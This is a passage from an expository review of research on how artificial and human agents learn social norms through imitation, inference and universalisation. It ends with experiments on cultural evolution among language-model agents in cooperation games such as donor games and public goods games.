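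Köster and colleagues think the silly rule gave agents practice, because more violations early in training meant more opportunities to learn to recognise a mark and aim at it. Köster and colleagues also cite an earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which silly rules helped members judge whether their group was still enforcing its rules.

This practice reduced the group's total by 20 points for each correct punishment and 55 for each mistaken one. Groups with the silly rule therefore earned more in total only in the middle stages of training, even though they avoided poison better throughout. The advantage tended to be larger when the poison's effects were harder to trace, but not consistently.

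The agents also did not decide what to forbid. The environment marked offenders and rewarded those who punished them. Without knowing about the poison, agents could not tell the useful rule from the silly one. A rule against the most nutritious berry would have given them the same practice.

### Inferring a rule from a sacrifice

If everyone obeys a rule, there may be no punishments to learn from. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that can learn the rule anyway. These agents assume that others pursue their own interests but may also share some rules. A hungry agent that walks around a patch of ripe apples may be following a rule against entering other agents' territory, since self-interest can't explain the detour.

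The agents update their beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(rule | action) = P(action | rule) × P(rule) / P(action).

P(rule) is the probability the observer gave the rule before seeing the action, and P(action) is the overall probability of the action, whether or not the rule exists. To estimate P(action | rule), the observer assumes that people usually, but not always, choose what is best for them. The probability of an action is proportional to e^Q, where Q is its value to the person, and a rule lowers Q for actions that break it.

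In the running example, contributing leaves a player 12 units worse off. Suppose Q is measured in tens of units, and breaking a rule feels as bad as losing 30 units. Without a rule, a player then contributes with probability 1/(1 + e^1.2), or 23%. If a rule requires players to contribute, contributing is better by 18 units, and the probability rises to 1/(1 + e^−1.8), or 86%. Each contributor the observer sees therefore multiplies the odds of such a rule by 3.7.

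As in the earlier comparison of common sacrifices and indulgences, free riding is much weaker evidence. A rule against contributing would make players keep their money 99% of the time, but 77% would keep it anyway, so each free rider multiplies the odds of that rule by only 1.3. If the observer starts by giving either rule a probability of 10%, its beliefs change as follows:

| People seen | Probability that a rule requires contributing, if all contribute | Probability that a rule forbids contributing, if all free ride |
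|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 29% | 12% |
| 2 | 60% | 15% |
| 3 | 85% | 19% |
| 4 | 95% | 23% |

After four contributors, one free rider lowers the probability of a rule from 95% to about 80%. An agent that learns this way is less easily misled by common selfishness than a conformist is.

An observer can still be wrong about why people make a sacrifice. Many participants in public goods experiments seem to contribute because they misunderstand the game, and an observer who assumes they understand it will infer a norm that doesn't exist. The observer would also infer a rule just as quickly if four people each burned 12 units in the ceremony.

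Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested their agents in a world with apple trees, a river that needed cleaning, and private territories. Three experienced agents followed five rules, and a newcomer had to identify them from 68 possible rules. One rule required cleaners to clean the river when it was more than 30% polluted. The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from punishment by trial and error need millions of steps. Groups that followed the rules also collected more reward and kept their fields productive, mostly because they cleaned the river.

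However, the newcomer believed in too many rules. By the end, it had found 83% of the rules the others followed, but these made up only 32% of the rules it accepted. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, nobody moved about when the river was more than 55% polluted, and the newcomer concluded that moving at such times was forbidden. It also missed farmers' obligation to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers often couldn't catch up with the cleaners to pay them, so the newcomer gave this rule a probability of only about 40%.

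When the researchers replaced old agents with new ones, prohibitions could survive even if each agent lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Many obligations applied only to agents in one role, so there were few others to learn them from, and agents often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

Three learners that started with no rules also came to agree on several, by trying out possible rules and treating one another's attempts as evidence. Many of these rules were silly. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that silly rules arose because they had built in a dislike of breaking rules, which can sustain a useless or harmful rule once the agents believe in it. They expect better rules from agents that are more selective about which ones they follow.

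### Copying people whom others admire

Admiration is another sign of approval, and an agent that copies admired people doesn't need to know which rule they are following. Battu and Srinivasan (2020), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation in public good games*, simulated 100 agents whose choice of whom to copy depended on both payoff and prestige. Donating costs an agent 1 unit but raises its prestige by 1 point, while free riding lowers its prestige by 1 point. Each agent donates if enough others did so in the previous round, and each has its own threshold for "enough". After ten rounds, it meets a random agent and copies that agent's threshold with a probability of

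1/(1 + e^(−ηΔr)) × 1/(1 + e^(−βΔπ)).

Here Δr is how much more prestige the other agent has, and Δπ is how much more it has earned. The parameters η and β determine how strongly agents respond to each difference.

Over ten rounds, an agent that always donates falls 10 units behind one that never does, but leads it by 20 points in prestige. If η and β are both 0.5, the free rider copies the donor with probability 0.7%, and the donor copies the free rider with probability 0.0045%. In general, copying between these two agents favours the donor if η is more than half of β.

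In the simulations, cooperation was high when β was below about 0.6 and η was at least as large. It never became established when β was 2, even if η was also 2. Battu and Srinivasan attribute this to too strong a bias towards payoff. Another possible reason is that the formula multiplies the two terms, so a large disadvantage in either score almost rules out copying. If β is 2 and a donor has earned 10 units less than a free rider, the free rider would copy the donor only about twice in a billion meetings, however great the donor's prestige.

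Copying by prestige can pass on a group's values but can't correct them. Battu and Srinivasan assume that donating brings prestige. If people admired wealth instead, copying the admired would mean copying the highest earners, and free riding would spread. If they admired those who burn the most in the ceremony, burning would spread.

### Misreading approval

People rarely break a well-enforced norm, so a newcomer sees few punishments to learn from. Suppose people break a norm in 2% of encounters and others punish half of the violations. A newcomer who watches 100 encounters has a 37% chance of seeing no punishment at all. Newcomers may also miss punishments that happen in private.

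An observer can also mistake an attack for a sanction. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents sometimes hit one another when competing for the same berries, and a classifier trained on these hits may at first learn something like "punish anyone close to a berry you want". A message can make the reason for a punishment clearer. *Punish and Voice* compared punishment, messages and both together in a public goods game. According to its full title, punishment enhances cooperation when combined with a signal about the norm.

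Even when the reason is clear, it may have little to do with the good of the group. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that much enforcement rests on familiarity. People tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so they are friendlier to someone who behaves as usual. If so, they will also be less friendly to the first person who contributes in a group of free riders. This explanation fits the experiments in which common behaviour came to seem more moral, and it means that a newcomer may learn little more from approval than from counting how many people do each thing.

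People also learn from one another how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls the rules about punishment "metanorms" and notes that they differ considerably between societies. If newcomers copy how others punish, punishing the wrong target can become customary.

What people say they want may also be incomplete. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that people usually mention only their first choice. Suppose half of a group would most like to ban cars from the town centre and half would most like to leave the streets as they are, but everyone's second choice is to ban cars at weekends. An agent that learns from what they say will not learn about this compromise, but a vote that asked for second choices would reveal it.

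What is approved can also change after an agent has learned it. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses robots that learn norms from collections of text such as children's stories. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that parents have since given up, and a robot that can't update its norms may help to preserve those ideas. Continuing to learn would solve this problem, but Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did worse when their classifiers kept learning.

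### Approved but not socially desirable

None of these mistakes would matter to an agent that knew exactly what its group approved of, but such an agent could still do harm. Leibo and colleagues call a behaviour normative when a conventional pattern of sanctions, widely shared among strangers, encourages it or discourages the alternative. A pattern is conventional if people reproduce it because of precedent. One test is to imagine changing someone's memories. If a person who remembered everybody answering the phone with "duck duck duck" would do the same, then answering with "hello" is a convention. Likewise, if people punish one behaviour but would have punished the opposite had they remembered different sanctions, their sanctions are conventional.

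The definition doesn't mention whether the behaviour benefits anyone. In the earlier example, three contributors each fined a free rider 5 units. Suppose that in a second group, three free riders each fine contributors 5 units instead. If punishing costs nothing, a newcomer earns:

| Group | If the newcomer contributes | If the newcomer keeps its money | Group total if everyone obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
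| Fines free riders | 32 | 29 | 128 |
| Fines contributors | −7 | 20 | 80 |

If the fines are conventional and most of society follows the same pattern, contributing is normative in the first group and free riding in the second. The harmful norm is more secure because obeying it leaves the newcomer 27 units better off, compared with 3 units in the first group. The gain is larger because free riding is profitable even without fines.

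Leibo and colleagues conjecture that populations tend to maintain their norms and that new members adopt them, because each sanction people see makes them more likely to comply and to sanction others. They also argue that individuals can't change a norm on their own. In the second group, a newcomer who contributed would be fined without changing the norm.

*The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) connects simulations like these with an older idea, that norms are correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, everyone acts on a signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by being the only one to ignore it. This can explain why a norm lasts, but a group may have several equilibria, some worse for everyone than others. Planting blue berries can be an equilibrium if agents punish planting other colours heavily enough.

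Behaviour that people approve of, such as voting, keeping promises and returning lost wallets, is often good for the group. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this is because societies may have been under pressure to invent or imitate norms that solve collective problems. Approval is therefore useful evidence that a behaviour is good for the group when an agent knows little else about it.

But the same paper gives examples of what it calls pathological appropriateness. People once considered slavery appropriate. A norm of helping out can benefit a group while unfairly burdening some of its members. In many workplaces, for example, women volunteer more often for tasks that bring little reward, and colleagues ask them to do so more often. A norm against talking about politics can keep people from finding out how many others dislike an authoritarian regime. An agent that learned what was approved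 in such a country would learn not to talk about politics.

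## Choosing what to copy by goals and consequences

An agent could evaluate a behaviour before copying it, for example by checking whether the demonstrator shares its goals or by working out what would happen if everyone behaved that way. An agent that relies on its group's approval does not check whether the behaviour benefits anyone.

### Copying those who want the same things

A vegan in an unfamiliar restaurant shouldn't copy the order of a committed meat eater, however well that person knows the menu. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, use this example to show why skill and success are not enough to go by. In their model, the reward an observer can expect from copying someone is proportional to

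(similarity of their preferences) × (how well the demonstrator does by its own standards).

Observers can use Bayes' rule to infer people's preferences from their choices, much as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents inferred rules. If people mostly choose what they like, someone who walks past a purple gem to reach a yellow one probably prefers yellow.

In the first of three experiments, participants moved through a simple computer world and earned more for one colour of gem than for the other. They watched two simulated agents, one that always went for yellow gems and one that always went for purple. The researchers then hid the gems, so participants could see only which path each agent took. In 126 of 144 choices (87.5%), participants followed the agent that shared their preference. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) apparently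 describes the same participants and adds a test with new gems whose value they had not been told. In its two rounds, 69% and 76% still followed the agent that had shared their preference.

People often have to choose which stranger to copy. In the second experiment, the agents had reddish or bluish avatars, and each colour group tended to share a preference. Participants with grey avatars copied a stranger from the group that shared their taste 79% of the time. Participants whose avatars matched the other group's colour still copied a stranger from the group that shared their taste 69% of the time, so they weren't just copying agents who looked like them. In the third experiment, participants agreed with the red group about the colour of items and with the blue group about their shape. They mostly copied a red agent when the hidden items differed in colour and a blue agent when the items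 differed in shape.

The researchers acknowledge that each agent's actions in these experiments affected only itself, so an agent that wanted the same thing as the demonstrator never came into conflict with it. Two selfish players of the public goods game have the same goal only in the sense that each wants as many units as possible for itself, just as two bidders for one painting each want to own it.

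Suppose an observer thinks each player is equally likely to be selfish or group-minded. Contributing lowers a player's own income by 12 units and raises the group's total by 12. Under the formula used earlier for inferring rules, a selfish player has a 23% probability of contributing and a group-minded one 77%. Someone who contributes twice is therefore 92% likely to be group-minded, and someone who keeps the money twice is 92% likely to be selfish. A group-minded observer will copy the contributors, even if a free rider in the group earns 44 units, while a selfish observer who draws the same conclusions will copy the free rider. Four selfish observers can judge one another's goals perfectly and still end up with 20 units each.

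Filtering by goals therefore preserves the observer's existing goals. This helps a group-minded agent, which might otherwise copy the highest earner, but it gives a selfish agent no reason to cooperate. Filtering can also mislead the observer, because a player who contributes out of confusion or fear of a fine looks group-minded.

### What if everyone did that?

To universalise a behaviour is to ask what would happen if everyone adopted it. In the running example, players earn 32 units each if all contribute and 20 if nobody does, so an agent that universalises will contribute. The free rider's 44 units don't count, because nobody can earn them when everyone free rides. The working definition of "socially desirable" is also based on what would happen if everyone adopted a behaviour, measured by the group's total, so an agent that knows the payoffs and universalises correctly will find the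 socially desirable option. In the stag hunt, it will choose stag (4 against 3). On the road, both sides score the same, so a driver still has to look at which side the others use.

Philosophers associate the idea with Immanuel Kant, but his test was different. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) explains that a Kantian agent asks whether it can imagine, without contradiction, a world in which everyone acts on its principle, not whether it would like that world. If everyone made false promises to get money, for instance, the practice of promising would not exist. On another reading, an action is wrong if it would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone did it. Free riding fails on this reading because a free rider wants to profit from other people's contributions, and there would be none if everyone did the same. Comparing 32 with 20 is closer to *Designed to Cooperate* (2021), in which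 each machine asks what action it would want all of them to take.

Some people do judge behaviour this way. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, told participants about twenty holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches far more fish. If one or two people use it, the stock is unaffected, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. In both versions of the story, John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will, so he would do no harm. When the others had no interest in the hook, 76% of participants thought that John could use it, but only 44% did when the others all wanted to use it and held back to protect the fish.

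Participants might have inferred from the others' restraint that the hook was taboo. So in a second experiment, the others always refused the hook out of loyalty to traditional fishing, and the researchers varied whether its widespread use would destroy the fish. When it would, 51% of participants accepted John's using the hook, compared with 93% when it wouldn't. In a third experiment, John ran a tour boat, and a new motor oil would kill the fish if everyone used it but would not harm his business. Acceptance was again lower when the others were interested in using the oil (42%) than when they weren't (71%), so participants were considering everyone who used the lake.

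Only a minority clearly reasoned like this. When participants judged six versions with different numbers of interested people, 55% always allowed the hook and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly when the number of interested people became large enough to harm the fish. In a similar study of children aged 4 to 11, about four in five gave the same answer to both stories they heard. Of the rest, 26 changed their answer in the direction that universalisation predicts and 11 in the opposite direction. All these participants judged a character in a story, which is easier than giving up one's own fish.

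Le Pargneux's *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (2025) reviews related evidence from a study of queue-jumping, *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022). Participants' judgements correlated most strongly with what they said would happen if people could always jump the queue in that way. This is only a correlation, and disapproving of queue-jumping may itself lead people to expect worse consequences.

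John's hook harms nobody if he is the only one using it, whereas a single free rider in the running example immediately lowers the group's total by 12 units. An agent that cares about the total can therefore reject free riding without universalising. But universalising can also lead an agent that cares only about its own income to contribute, because it would earn 32 units if everyone contributed and 20 if nobody did.

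### Four norms compared

An agent may give the universalised outcome some weight but not let it decide everything. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior*, modelled agents that play a prisoner's dilemma and follow a norm to varying degrees. An agent whose partner cooperates with probability *y* chooses its own probability of cooperating, *x*, to maximise

(1 − v)·p(x, y) + v·f(x, y).

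Here p(x, y) is the agent's payoff, f(x, y) scores its behaviour by the norm, and *v* is the weight it gives the norm, from 0 to 1. Mintz and Fu compared four norms:

| Norm | f(x, y) | What the agent values | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | p(y, x) | its partner's payoff | cooperation can emerge in many games |
| Universalisability | p(x, x) | what it would earn if everyone acted as it does | cooperation can emerge in more games |
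| Reciprocity | e^(−(x − y)²) | behaving like its partner | cooperation does not emerge |
| Equity | e^(−(p(x, y) − p(y, x))²) | earning the same as its partner | cooperation does not emerge |

Agents reproduce according to their payoffs alone, so caring about a norm brings no direct advantage. Agents also cannot see how much their partners care.

In the two-player version of the running example, an agent contributes whatever its partner does if its weight on universalisability is above 25% or its weight on compassion is above 20%. Now suppose a lone contribution returns only 13 units to each player, so the free rider earns 33 instead of 36 and the contributor earns 13 instead of 16. An agent with a weight on universalisability between 8% and 37% will then contribute if its partner does and keep its money if its partner doesn't. For compassion, the range is 5% to 35%.

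These conditional cooperators allow cooperation to start. Among defectors they defect like everyone else, so they lose nothing and can become common by chance. If an unconditional cooperator then appears, they cooperate with it while still defecting against defectors. Cooperation can take over if there are enough conditional cooperators, though in some games no number of them is enough.

Cooperation could invade in more games under universalisability than under compassion. Mintz and Fu attribute this to a wider range of weights that produce conditional cooperation. By their formulas, however, the range is narrower under universalisability (29 percentage points in the example, against 30 under compassion), so the reason for the advantage is unclear.

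The results also depend on a mixed pair, one contributor and one free rider, earning less in total than the midpoint between two contributors and two free riders. Two contributors earn 64 units and two free riders earn 40, so the midpoint is 52. In the modified example, a mixed pair earned 46. When mixed pairs earned more than the midpoint, simulated agents guided by universalisability could sometimes maintain cooperation but could not start it.

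Reciprocity and equity both fail because an agent that wants only to match its partner has no reason to cooperate first. Equity amounts to matching in the running example because two players' payoffs differ by 20 units times the difference in how often they contribute, so they earn the same only if they contribute equally often. Tit-for-tat does cooperate first, but it can only influence partners who look ahead to later rounds, which Mintz and Fu's selfish agents don't do.

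### Objections to universalising

An agent can compare 32 with 20 only if it knows both numbers. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* describes universalisation as slow thinking that takes much effort and information. But an agent needn't work out everything itself. It can compare a group in which everyone contributes with a similar group in which nobody does. Somebody else can also supply the missing fact. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), for example, told language-model agents how much use a shared resource could bear. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) suggests asking the people whose reactions matter, such as shop owners who would have to respond to widespread theft.

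The answer also depends on how the agent describes its behaviour. Levine and colleagues ask whether John's rule is that everybody may use the hook, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on 17 July. The last two rules would do little harm if everyone adopted them. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* partly avoids this problem by testing an action together with the agent's reasons for it. If John wants more fish and would use the hook whatever his name or the date, his reason applies to everyone who wants more fish.

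Reasons can also justify a narrower rule. Other drivers might start to ignore sirens if ambulances used them on every trip, but sirens would still work if ambulances used them only in emergencies. An emergency changes the consequences of using a siren, while being named John does not. Even so, an agent looking for an excuse can misstate its reasons, and an observer who sees only one action has to guess those reasons.

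Some behaviour is good only if not everyone does it. If everyone became a dentist, nobody would grow food. Levine and colleagues therefore ask what would happen if everyone felt free to become one, which is harmless because few people want to. This test helps less when many people want to do the same thing. If nineteen others are interested in using the fishing hook, the test rules out even one person using it, although the lake could support two. Drawing lots for two hooks would be a better rule, and everyone could adopt it.

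Mintz and Fu point out that universal cooperation isn't always best, even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a free rider paired with a contributor earned 60 units instead of 36. A mixed pair would then earn 76 in total, more than the 64 that two contributors earn. If everyone had to contribute with the same probability, the best choice would be 75%, for an average of 33.5 units. Players who took turns contributing would average 38. An agent that compares only probabilities of contributing will never discover that taking turns is better, because it isn't among the options the agent tests.

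The most practical objection is that an agent who follows a cooperative rule alone is worse off, because the rule assumes that others follow it too. One contributor among three free riders earns 8 units instead of 20. The group's total still rises from 80 to 92, so an unselfish agent might accept the loss. But if one of two hare hunters switches to stag, their total falls from 6 to 3 and neither hunter gains.

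The usual reply is to make the rule conditional on what others do. The table compares four rules over ten rounds of the four-player game:

| Rule | Each earns if all four follow it | A lone follower among free riders earns |
|---|---|---|
| Always contribute | 320 | 80 |
| Contribute first, then only if all the others just did | 320 | 188 |
| Contribute only once all the others have | 200 | 200 |
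| Never contribute | 200 | 200 |

The first two rules tie for best under universalisation, so to choose the second, an agent also has to ask how each rule does when others don't follow it. The second rule limits the loss to 12 units, but one mistake would end cooperation for good, so in practice it would need a way to resume cooperation after a mistake. *Designed to Cooperate* likewise proposes seeking cooperation first as a rule that everyone could adopt, but warns that agents may find it hard to adopt even where it would give the best payoffs.

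### When cooperators disagree about what is best

Agents that all want to cooperate may still rank outcomes differently. Suppose two players must each choose a plan. If both follow plan A, the first player earns 40 units and the second earns 24. If both follow plan B, they earn 28 and 30. If they follow different plans, each earns 20. An agent that wants the highest total prefers A, which yields 64 units against 58. An agent that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible prefers B, where the lowest payoff is 28 instead of 24. Two such agents may both universalise carefully and still pick different plans, earning 20 each. Plan A is more "socially desirable" under the working definition, but only because that definition is based solely on the total.

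Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, describe such standards as welfare functions, which score an outcome by the payoffs of everyone involved. They call a welfare function impartial if swapping the players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. Impartiality rules out some demands. If one plan gives two players 15 and 10 and another gives them 1 and 11, no impartial welfare function scores the second higher. But adding up payoffs and protecting the worst-off are both impartial, so impartiality doesn't settle the choice between A and B.

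The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with a single cooperative outcome, the agents usually cooperated. In games with several, they did somewhat worse with partners trained on the same welfare function and much worse with partners trained on a different one. Some agents mistook a partner's different standard for defection and punished it.

Stastny and colleagues then gave an agent a set of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seemed to be following a different function from its own, the agent chose again from its set, and it punished only behaviour that fitted none of the functions in the set. In one of the two test games, cooperation now failed only when the partners' sets had nothing in common. But a flexible agent is easy to exploit, because if it accepts two welfare functions and its partner insists on one of them, it ends up following that one.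 The experiments also assumed that agents knew each other's rewards.

People may settle such disagreements by imagining what they would agree to if they could negotiate, which psychologists call virtual bargaining. This process has its own bias. In five experiments by Le Pargneux and Cushman, participants judged whether one person could fairly ask another to do an unpleasant task that would benefit both. Their judgements favoured whoever had more bargaining power.

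### How much of this is imitation

Participants who followed another agent to a hidden gem were clearly imitating, because they had no other way to know which path to take. An agent that contributes because it works out that 32 is more than 20 is not imitating, since it would contribute even if it had never seen anyone do so. When there are two options with known payoffs, an agent can learn from watching others only whether they are likely to contribute too.

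Observation matters more when the options aren't obvious. A fisher may never think of drawing lots for hooks until she sees another village do it. She can then ask what would happen if her own village adopted the rule, and propose it because of the results she expects, even if the other village is poor and her neighbours have never heard of the idea. She copies the rule because she has judged it worth copying. If every village she knows either bans the hook or lets everyone use it, she will choose the ban by the same reasoning.

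## Imitation among language-model agents

A bystander who watches two tit-for-tat players cooperate can't see how either would respond to a free rider. Agents built on language models can avoid this problem, because one agent can give another its whole strategy in writing, including the parts it has never used. A language-model agent acts on text that a large language model generates in response to a prompt, so adding a strategy to the prompt can change what the agent does immediately, without retraining.

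A new language-model agent may also start with a reworded copy of a successful agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any task. People who use agents can copy one another by choosing the same model and giving it similar instructions. An agent may instead read how others behaved and how well they did, and respond in its own way.

In several of these experiments, the researchers' program replaces agents that earn little with copies of agents that earn more. Strategies then spread much as they would if agents copied high earners, but no agent decides to copy anything, and the agents may have no information about one another's success.

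### Advice from the best earners

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment in which twelve agents played a donor game, each starting with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents met in random pairs. The donor gave up any amount it chose, and the recipient received twice that amount. Roles alternated and no two agents met twice, so a donor could not expect its recipient to repay it. But the donor could see what share of its resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. An agent that gave little could therefore expect less from later partners.

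If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10 units. If donors always give everything, the group's total grows by half in the first round and doubles in each of the other eleven, so agents finish with an average of 30,720 units.

After the last round, the six agents with the most resources survived. The researchers gave six new agents the survivors' planned strategies, in words, and their final scores, but nothing about the unsuccessful agents. They instructed the new agents to modify this advice into strategies of their own. The researchers ran this for ten generations, five times with each of three models.

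Agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became richer over the generations in three of the five runs. Those running on OpenAI's GPT-4o became poorer in all five, though only slightly in absolute terms. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, agents in several runs became richer before their wealth fell sharply. In example strategies from the first and tenth generations, the planned opening donation rose from 40% to 62% for Claude and fell from 20% to 6% for GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

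Small initial differences may have mattered a great deal. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect there is a threshold below which a population will inevitably end up defecting, though five runs are too few to establish one.

In another version of the experiment, donors could spend some of their own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents ended up richer with this option, although they used it in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

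Donations could have risen among Claude agents for two reasons. Generous agents may have earned more, because others withheld donations from stingy ones, and so passed more of their advice to the next generation. In the best Claude run, the survivors of six generations were more generous than the agents they outlasted. New Claude agents may also have made the advice more generous when they rewrote it, regardless of what had succeeded before. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that newcomers were often more generous than the survivors in the Claude run, and less generous in the GPT-4o run. They could not rule out that the rewriting explained part of the trend.

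### Selection and drift in copied text

A text is under selection if it spreads because the agents that use it do well, and it drifts if it changes as agents copy it, however well they do. Biologists usually reserve "drift" for random change, but here it includes systematic change, because a language model may change a text in the same direction each time it rewrites it.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that separates the two. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, multiplied and subtracted five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other charged them 1 unit for each token they wrote (a token is a short piece of text, often a word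 or part of one). When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation" for a new agent.

In a third, neutral condition, there was no money. The program removed two random agents per round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Any consistent change there must come from the rewriting. The table shows averages over ten runs:

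| Condition | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for text | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The model that rewrote the prompts received less information here than in the donor game. It was given only the old prompt, without scores or any explanation of what the market rewarded. The agents were also not told the payment rule or whether their answers were right. At first, the average agent lost about the same amount in both markets, 215 units a round in the first and 209 in the second. Agents broke even at 80% accuracy in one market and at 100 tokens in the other.

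Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the market with fines, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, so the fines may not account for the whole increase. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant, and rewriting probably contributed less than that in the market with fines, where the program replaced fewer than one agent per round, compared with two in the neutral condition. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than without selection. The final number of tokens was not significantly higher, so Pilgrim and colleagues do not attribute the increase in tokens to selection.

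In the market that charged for text, selection overcame any such tendency in the rewriting. The surviving prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator", and in eight of the ten runs all the final agents descended from a single founder. The model got more sums right when it wrote out the steps, so prompts that saved text also produced mistakes, though nobody had set out to reward wrong answers. Someone who copies a profitable prompt also copies effects that don't show up in the owner's profits.

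Researchers could use the same kind of control in the donor game, which, unlike arithmetic, is a social dilemma. They would choose the survivors at random and leave out their scores, because a newcomer that sees scores can still favour the best advice. If donations among Claude agents still rose, the rewriting would be responsible. If donations rose only when the richest agents survived and passed on their scores, generosity would have spread because it was successful.

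### Copying another user's choice of model

People who use AI assistants often can't say what strategy their assistant follows, but they can recommend the assistant to a friend. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who copied one another in this way. Each user had one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and told it to be "Collective" or "Selfish", or used a near-synonym of either word.

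The researchers had each model write strategies in words and then turn them into computer programs. They collected 512 programs for every combination of model, instruction and game, and each user received one at random from the matching set. In the games, players saw only how many of the others had cooperated in the previous round.

After four games, each user looked at one other user, chosen at random from the whole population. The copier saw that user's model, type of instruction and payoff, but not the program. With all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, user *i* adopted the model and instruction of user *j* with a probability of

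1/(1 + e^(−(π_j − π_i))).

If both users had earned the same, the probability of switching was 50%. It rose to 73% when the other user had the largest possible advantage and fell to 27% when the other user had the largest possible disadvantage. Each comparison therefore favoured the more successful user only mildly, but the simulation ran for 2,000 generations. A user who switched also received a new program from the set for the new combination, and that program could behave quite differently from the one that had done well.

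The researchers used three games of 20 rounds. The first was a public goods game with a multiplier of 2. In the second, everyone received a benefit if at least half the group contributed. The third involved a shared resource that regrew unless players took too much. The table gives final results averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare is 0% at the lowest possible group total and 100% at the highest.

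| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Threshold | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In groups of 64, copying peers who earned more led to poor results in all three games. This is partly because a contributor to the public good gets back half of its contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64, so it loses much more by contributing in the larger group.

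Willis and colleagues suggest that selection between groups also helped in the small groups. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of Collective users, and such groups do very well. For groups of 64, the chance is about one in 18 billion billion. However, the result barely changed when everyone played 16 games per generation instead of four, so it doesn't depend on a few users being lucky with their groups. Another reason may be that many of the programs contribute only if enough others did in the previous round. In a group of four, one more contributor can be enough to keep the rest contributing.

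Selfish programs behaved differently depending on the model. In the public goods game, groups of Selfish Gemini programs still achieved good results, while groups of Selfish GPT programs came close to the worst possible outcome. The Selfish GPT programs spread the most. In groups of 64, they accounted for 65% of users in the public goods game and 80% in the threshold game.

When users responded more strongly to payoffs, the share of Collective users generally fell further. The researchers used small, inexpensive models that did little reasoning, and the users had no brand loyalty and could switch easily. The researchers present the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.

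### When agents play in pairs

Copying successful agents has been less destructive in two-player games. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A simulation then started with four agents of each attitude. It repeatedly copied one agent, favouring those with higher payoffs, and removed another, until all twelve had the same attitude. The simulation did the copying, so no agent saw another's payoff.

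If payoffs made no difference, each attitude would take over in a third of the runs. Aggression took over in only 2% to 27%, depending on the model and the style of prompt, and cooperation was the most common outcome in ten of the twelve combinations. Even when eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, aggression took over less often than the 67% expected by chance. Mistakes made aggression more likely to take over. When each action had a 10% chance of flipping, a population with an aggressive majority became entirely aggressive in 52% to 77% of runs.

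One style of prompt, which asked the models to criticise and improve their own strategies, helped the aggressive strategies most. Revision raised the earnings of Claude Sonnet 4.6's aggressive strategies from 61% to 91% of what its cooperative ones earned. In populations that started with an aggressive majority and made no mistakes, aggression took over 59% of the time, up from 12%. Agents that pass on improved strategies may therefore pass on better ways of exploiting others.

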